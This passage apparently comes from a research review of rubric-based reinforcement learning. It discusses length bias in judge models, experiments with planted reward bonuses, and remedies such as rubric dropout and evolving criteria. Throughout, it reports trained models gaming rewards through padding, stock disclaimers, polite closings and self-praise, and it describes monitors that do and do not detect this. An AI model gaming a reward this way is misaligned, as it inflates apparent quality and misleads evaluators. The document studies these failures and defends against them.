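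A model that writes nearly three times as much can score lower on this scale even if the proportion of its claims that are false stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false showed no such relationship (−0.01). Counting errors is still reasonable, because a longer answer with the same error rate exposes readers to more false statements. However, the lower rating for factual correctness should not be read as evidence that the model's medical knowledge has declined.

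A preference for the shorter answers would normally be strong evidence against the trained model, but the instructions encouraged that preference here, so the 78.4% is weaker evidence.

In *Eat Your Precision*, a separate team (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment. They trained the same Qwen model on the same medical and science rubrics, but with a different training judge, and had GPT-5.4 compare the answers under the same judging instructions. In medicine, the trained model beat the original in only 3.1% of comparisons, and its answers grew from 2,432 characters to 9,195. One answer about allergies and coughing ended with "Stay well!" and the signature "Qwen", then repeatedly added notes and signed off again until it broke off mid-sentence. A judge would not need special instructions to mark that answer down. In science, the trained model won 38.6% of comparisons, close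 to Mahmoud and colleagues' 37.6%.

Ryu and colleagues then tried different judging instructions on some of their other models. Two of these had been trained on modified rewards and wrote about 6,700 characters per answer. They won 14.3% and 20.7% of comparisons with the untrained model under the original instructions, and 65.2% and 88.6% under the new ones. The answers were no better, so whether a rubric-trained model is judged worse than its starting point can depend on how the judge is told to weigh length. The researchers did not report the most useful result, which is how the model trained on the ordinary rubric reward did under the new instructions. Settling whether training made the answers better or worse would require human comparisons, which neither team collected.

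### Missing penalties as the cause

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the decline came from the balance of the criteria, since presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up 14.9 points, and 49.6% of the absence criteria, down 2 points.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
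| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Freedom from factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers improved most, and they are among the easiest criteria to meet, since a stock sentence about consulting a doctor is often enough. Specific statements carry half the weight but improved by only 12.6 points, because the model has to know the fact.

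When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training, meeting presence criteria correlated with length at 0.53, while meeting absence criteria did not correlate with length. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, because training raised both length and the number of presence criteria met, and any two things that rise over the same period will correlate. They acknowledge this and suggest changing the weights to test the explanation.

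Ryu and colleagues had a language model raise the weights of the absence criteria and trained again. The new model won 8.5% of comparisons instead of 3.1%, but its answers were still 9,106 characters long, so the imbalance in the weights is not the whole cause. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, one against unnecessary content and one against factual errors, gave a win rate of 4.3%.

Part of the reason may be that each criterion gets a single verdict for the whole answer. An answer with one unnecessary paragraph fails the criterion against padding, so adding more does not lower its reward further. Ryu and colleagues changed the reward so that it also depended on the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, which meant that every superfluous sentence lowered it. The win rate rose to 68.0%, the average answer shrank to 3,533 characters, and the model still met nearly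 as much of the rubric. This is the strongest evidence that missing penalties cause the decline, but it is not conclusive because the new reward measures much the same qualities that the judging instructions emphasize.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs. Both teams used only a 7-billion-parameter model and rubrics that language models had written. A larger model might be able to supply more of the facts that the criteria require and depend less on disclaimers and lists.

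### Trained models that people preferred

Results have been more favourable when people have judged models trained on rubric rewards. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. Another model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan for each goal. A frozen copy of the model being trained graded the plans, with the advantage of seeing the criteria and a reference solution, which the model writing the plans could not see.

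The researchers took precautions that Mahmoud and colleagues' runs lacked. Plans had become much longer in early experiments, so the researchers subtracted one point from the reward, which otherwise ranged from 0 to 1, if a plan exceeded 750 words. To satisfy a criterion, the relevant part of a plan also had to comply with seven general guidelines, including that it should be specific, have no overlooked flaws and avoid unnecessary cost. Every criterion that checked whether a plan included something therefore also involved a check for faults.

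Even so, after about step 120, grades from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace with the model's grades for itself, which rose throughout training. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the model's grades. The model also graded its plans as becoming more cost-efficient, while Claude graded them as becoming less cost-efficient. The researchers chose the version from step 100 for their main tests.

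They then recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare that version's plans with the original model's. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes per comparison.

| Question | Experts choosing the trained model |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
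| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps | 36.4% |

So experts can confirm gains measured by a model's own grading, at least when training stops early and length is limited. The average overall rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. As in Mahmoud and colleagues' ratings, coverage improved and clutter increased, but here the experts thought the better coverage was worth the clutter. The 750-word limit may have made the difference by forcing the model to choose what to include. The model still packed more steps into the same space, which is probably why the plans scored badly on feasibility. Goel and colleagues didn't ask people to rate plans written without the limit, so its contribution is uncertain.

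*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar human preference but doesn't describe such precautions. People compared 100 pairs of answers to science questions, preferring the rubric-trained model's answer in 72, the original model's in 15, and neither in 13. GPT-4o, using the rubric, chose the trained model's answer in 80. The original model had scored only 0.232 on the rubric, so its answers probably left out much that people wanted.

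Other tests replaced the training judge with an independent one. Rao and Callison-Burch used GPT-5.4-mini to regrade their small model, whose answers had become shorter during training. The improvement shrank from 0.039 to 0.023. GPT-5.4-mini found only 1 more perfect answer out of 81 after training, while the training judge found 9 more. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a retrieval task in which the gains persisted when two judges from outside the training graded the answers without the rubric. Those judges were given a reference answer and told to weigh correctness, completeness and relevance. Their instructions did not mention conciseness, the quality that suffered most in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, so a longer answer was unlikely to be marked down for its length.

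## Training experiments with planted biases, and tests of remedies

Independent judges can show that a rubric reward has failed, but seldom which bias caused the failure, because a judge model usually has several biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known bias in the reward and recorded when the trained model began to exploit it. They call this setup CHERRL.

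### A bonus for one feature

The reward in CHERRL has two parts:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

An ordinary judge model gives each answer a rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains one chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The bonus for the feature can be larger than the credit for important advice. If the feature were the closing line "Feel free to ask me more", an answer about nosebleeds would gain 0.5 for including it, but only 5/14, or about 0.36, for telling the person to lean forward and pinch the nose.

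Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench conversations and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. For each dataset, they ran the training with four different features: particular words, a fixed layout, blessings or similar polite closings, and self-praise.

Because the researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could date the start of reward hacking. They defined it as the first step at which the average bonus passed a threshold and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common date. In four runs, the 12 dates fell within 14 steps of one another. In the run that rewarded a three-part layout, they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

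Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. The last column of the table gives the trained model's score on HealthBench for the health runs and on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the others. Models trained without a bonus scored 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench.

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
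| Health | Polite closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | "Feel free" ending | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | "Empower" and related words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

Rewarding self-praise lowered the HealthBench score the most, from 47.4 to 36.1. The other two health runs still ended slightly above the untrained model's score of 42.8, so a developer who compared them only with that model would have recorded an improvement.

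### Why some features spread sooner

Wang and colleagues explain the different dates by how often each feature accompanied a good answer early in training. They counted an answer as successful if its rubric score exceeded 0.5, and calculated for the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

Suppose that 40 of 100 answers succeed, and 8 of those 40 contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise among successful answers are 8 to 32, or 0.25. If 20 of the 60 unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, the odds in that group are 20 to 40, or 0.5. The odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.5, which is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that self-praise is equally common in both groups.

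Training reinforces whole answers, so the rubric score helps make a feature more common if it often appears in successful answers, and the bonus then has more examples to reinforce. When a feature appears mostly in failed answers, the rubric score works against the bonus.

Within each set of tasks, features with higher odds ratios spread sooner. But each set has only three runs, and the highest ratio is 1.09, so the runs are better evidence that features of poor answers spread late than that features of good answers spread early. Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus and concluded that the pattern held, but a comparison across the two sets of tasks contradicts this. With a bonus of 0.3, the "feel free" ending had an odds ratio of 0.79 and took hold at step 133, while the three-part layout had a ratio of 0.88 and took hold at step 316. With a bonus of 1.0, the ending again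 had the lower ratio and took hold sooner.

Other properties of a feature must also matter, such as how often the model already writes it. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why hacking did not occur in two settings, which rewarded polite closings in the instruction tasks and a fixed layout in the health answers. Difficulty seems to affect how fast a feature spreads after hacking begins. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. In training, the layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. Every other feature spread by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of its onset.

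Length was not among the planted features. But if the explanation is right, a judge's preference for length should be one of the first biases that training exploits, because longer answers tend to meet more presence criteria and any model can write them.

### What a planted bonus cannot show

Natural biases are probably much smaller than these bonuses. OpenAI estimates that an answer from its own models would need about 8,400 extra characters to gain 0.5 on HealthBench. Reducing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed the "feel free" ending from step 91 to step 133. A bias worth a few hundredths of a point might take far longer to have an effect, or might never have one.

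A planted bonus is also simpler than a judge's natural preference for length. Every answer with the chosen feature gets the full bonus, and the feature is one that nobody needs. The natural preference grows with the length of the answer, may affect only the verdicts on vague criteria, and rewards text that is sometimes useful. Researchers can subtract the bonus from the reward to recover the original rubric score, but they cannot use subtraction to separate a judge's preference for length from the value of a fuller answer.

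The original rubric score may itself be biased. Two of the researchers regraded answers from 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That is fairly close agreement, but it doesn't show whether the judge's errors favoured longer or more confident answers.

Planted biases are better suited to testing detection methods, because the researchers know when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards from the six runs, without saying what they had planted. The best version of the agent estimated when hacking began with an average error of 20 training steps, at about $0.05 per run. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from each step in isolation, missed the hacking in three runs. A single friendly closing looks harmless, and only comparing early and late answers shows that such closings have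 become routine. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### Leaving criteria out at random

Researchers have tested several remedies on biases they did not plant. A bias can remain in four places, and the table shows which of these each remedy addresses and what extra resources it requires for training.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Added cost |
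|---|---|---|
| Leave random criteria out of the reward | How training uses the scores | No extra requests to the judge |
| Add or replace criteria during training | Qualities no criterion covers | Extra requests to a strong model for every question at every step |
| Refine the criteria before training | The criteria | Answers from strong models and several rewrites per question, once |
| Give absence criteria more weight | The criteria | One revision of the weights |
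| Deduct points for length | How training uses the scores | Almost none |

None of these remedies corrects the verdicts, which require a better judge or a committee of judges.

Yang and colleagues tested the first remedy, which they call Rubric Dropout. At every training step, they left a new random selection of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, out of the reward. The judge still graded each answer on the whole rubric. The same criteria counted for all 16 answers to a question, so their rewards remained comparable. In the nosebleed example, the short answer normally scores 12/14 and the longer one 14/14. When the criterion on blood thinners is left out, both score 12/12, so mentioning blood thinners brings no advantage in that step.

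The idea is to make any one criterion an unreliable source of reward. Let w be a criterion's weight and δ the difference between an answer's verdict on it (1 or 0) and the average verdict in the group. If each criterion drops out with probability f, then the answer's lead over its group has

mean = (1 − f) × sum of wδ

variance = f(1 − f) × sum of w²δ²

The mean shrinks by the same factor for every answer, so the ranking stays the same on average. The variance depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose f = 0.5 and two answers each lead by 6 points, with δ taken as 1 for simplicity. A lead from one criterion worth 6 points averages 3 with a standard deviation of 3, while a lead from six criteria worth 1 point each has the same average but a standard deviation of only 1.2. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a much less steady reward than an answer that is better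 in many ways.

Yang and colleagues present this as motivation, not as a proven mechanism. The same formula also suggests a weakness in the method. A long answer that collects a little undeserved credit on many criteria also has a steady lead, whichever criteria drop out. The method should therefore work better against tricks aimed at single criteria than against a general preference for length.

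The table compares results from training without dropout and with 50% dropout, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The gap is the training judge's score minus the score from the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model size and subject | Claude's score, without → with | Gap, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 → 30.1 | 40.3 → 38.4 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 → 57.4 | 37.2 → 29.5 |
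| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 → 26.2 | 46.9 → 44.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 → 43.7 | 46.6 → 43.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 → 16.3 | 50.0 → 52.5 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 → 37.8 | 48.1 → 43.9 |

The gap narrowed in five of the six cases but remained wide in all six. Dropout also did little to raise the best score a model reached. It makes training for too long less harmful, but stopping in time helps more. In science, the largest model without dropout peaked at 67.5 near step 200, about 10 points above the later average with dropout.

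Chance may explain the gains in medicine. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice, and it scored 26.2 and 23.1. The second score is no better than the score without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

If two criteria require the same thing and each is dropped half the time, both are absent in only a quarter of the steps. To address this, Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to Claude's scores. The largest gain came from the medical model that they trained twice, but in that model's other pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

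They did not compare answer lengths or confidence with and without dropout. A comparison would have been informative because, in science, every late answer from the model trained without dropout hit the length limit.

### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, extended human-written rubrics during training. For each question, a language model compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turned differences that the rubric had missed into new criteria, about eight per question after duplicates were removed. One of them was "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

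Their argument is that the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding those criteria lowers this limit if the judge's verdicts are correct and the new criteria belong in the rubric.

They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, with and without its correction for length.

| Training reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
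|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written rubric plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Human-written rubric plus criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| Human-written rubric plus criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0 | 30.4 |

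Training on the human-written rubric raised the win rate by 16 points, and training on a judge's overall score raised it by 12. Correcting for length removes both gains entirely. Specific criteria that people fixed in advance therefore did little to stop the trained model from winning with longer answers, although the correction may also remove some real improvement in quality.

The new criteria added about 8 points to the human-written rubric's win rate before the correction, but only 2.4 to 3.5 points after it. AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The fixed general criteria, which Rezaei and colleagues took from Viswanathan and colleagues' work on checklists, did about as well after the correction and required no comparisons during training. Some of the new criteria concern how an answer handles uncertainty, but a win rate does not measure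 whether the model's confidence became better justified.

A second system both adds and replaces criteria. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long reports with citations. GPT-4.1 wrote the first criteria from search results, and these stayed in use throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also read eight reports on each question and wrote criteria for strengths and faults that the rubric did not yet cover, such as copying sources word for word. The system kept at most five of these extra criteria per question, choosing those on which the reports' scores differed most. With 32 questions per step and 4,000 steps, this required about 128,000 requests for new criteria.

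The evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with the first criteria alone, and the gap widened as training continued. In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its answers unexpectedly contained Python code. GPT-4.1 detected this and wrote criteria against it, and the code became less common than under a fixed rubric.

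This method can miss a fault that all the answers share. If all eight reports end with the same padding, a criterion against padding does not distinguish between them, and GPT-4.1 is instructed to leave out such criteria. Similarly, once the criterion against code succeeds and no report contains any, it no longer distinguishes between the reports, so the system deletes it. Nothing then penalises code until GPT-4.1 notices it again.

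One of Rezaei and colleagues' two versions compares the current model with the starting model. This avoids the first problem, because the starting model's answers do not drift. After the length correction, that version's win rate was only 1.1 points higher than the other's.

Shao and colleagues also tracked output length, which fell, rose slowly and then fell again, perhaps because the model was adapting to its limit of 16,384 tokens. The 2-point gain does not show that evolving criteria restrain length, because it is a gain in benchmark scores, and longer answers score higher on HealthBench, one of the three benchmarks.

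### Refining the rubric on the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, finish revising the rubric before training starts. They argue that a reward has to be most accurate about the best answers. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2, training multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 by about 12 times as much as that of an answer with a reward of 0.5. A mistake about which answers deserve the top reward therefore does far more harm than a mistake about poor ones. A rubric is prone to such mistakes because good and excellent answers may both meet every criterion.

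Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each question, then revise the criteria to tell apart two strong answers by other models. In the fullest version, it revised them four times, each time using the two highest-scoring answers from a pool of 16. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each set of rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. On health questions, the trained model's win rate was 21.7% with the first rubrics, 22.4% after revision with a pair of good answers, 26.5% with a pair of excellent ones, and 34.4% after four revisions with varied excellent answers. The win rate also rose on general questions (from 31.3% to 39.7%) and in finance (from 37.2% to 49.6%).

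Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and choose the winners, so that different preferences in the rubric writer and the judge would not obscure the effect of the revisions. But if GPT-4.1 prefers longer answers, that preference could affect both the rubrics and the win rates. The HealthBench score, which rose from 30.0 to 35.1, is more independent because it uses physicians' rubrics. But by OpenAI's estimate, about 850 extra characters could produce the same increase.

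Zhang and colleagues expect that irrelevant features of the strong models' answers won't affect rubric scores. Whether this holds depends on which differences between answers GPT-4.1 turns into criteria. If the better of two long answers contains one more detail, the obvious new criterion is whether an answer includes that detail. Such criteria reward coverage, which was a flaw in Meta's first rubrics for sections of papers.

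### Penalties and weights inside the reward

Changing the weights or deducting points for length takes far fewer resources. Ryu and colleagues found that giving extra weight to absence criteria hardly shortened the answers, but rewarding the share of necessary and correct sentences did. Yang and colleagues instead gave more weight to criteria on which the 16 answers differ. In medicine, this lowered Claude's score from 28.2 to 27.0. They suspect that it concentrates the reward on the criteria the model is just learning to exploit. They used a simplified form of the method, so the original might do better.

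A deduction for length is hard to set at the right level. If training on the nosebleed rubric subtracts 0.06 for every 1,000 characters, roughly OpenAI's slope for HealthBench, an extra 80-character sentence lowers the score by about 0.005. If that sentence has a chance p of supplying the missing remark on blood thinners, it gains 2p/14 on average, so it is worth adding whenever p exceeds 3.4%. The deduction stops pure padding but still rewards guessing at what the rubric contains. It would have to be about 15 times as large to discourage sentences with less than an even chance of success, and an answer of 1,000 characters would then lose 0.9 points even if every sentence were necessary.

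A word limit avoids this problem because it doesn't penalize length until the answer reaches the limit, after which each new sentence has to replace another. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts preferred plans from a model trained with a 750-word limit. But the limit has to suit the question. A single limit for questions about a nosebleed and a cancer diagnosis would be too generous for the first or too strict for the second.

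### Fixed in advance or revised

Revising criteria during training loses part of the protection of fixing them in advance, because in both Rezaei and colleagues' method and *DR Tulu* the new criteria grade the same answers that prompted them. If an impressive digression in an answer leads the model that writes the criteria to reward the digression's topic, that answer's score rises immediately. Shan and Shao warn that when a rubric and a model change together, the criteria may drift, errors may reinforce themselves, and the result may depend heavily on the evaluator.

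The argument for revising a rubric is that, as Sadler said of essays, some qualities become apparent only when the marker sees the work. For example, nobody writing a rubric for a survey paper would think in advance to forbid Python code.

The risk is greater for presence criteria than for absence criteria, because a new presence criterion can reward an answer for extra text, whereas an absence criterion can only penalise what the answer contains. Developers could therefore keep the original rubric, add only absence criteria during training, and apply them from the next step onwards. This would exclude some useful presence criteria, and some risk would remain, since Moonshot's rules against self-praise and hedging may have encouraged false confidence.

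Revising the rubric during training also makes progress harder to measure, because rewards from different stages are based on different criteria. Rezaei and colleagues therefore tested on separate questions with fixed, human-written rubrics. The average score was 61.0 after training with the original criteria alone and 63.2 after training with the added ones too, so the additions did not lower performance on the human-written criteria.

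CHERRL would allow a more direct test. Researchers could plant a bonus for self-praise, let a model revise the rubric during training, and see whether the model writes a criterion against self-praise or comes to treat it as a merit.
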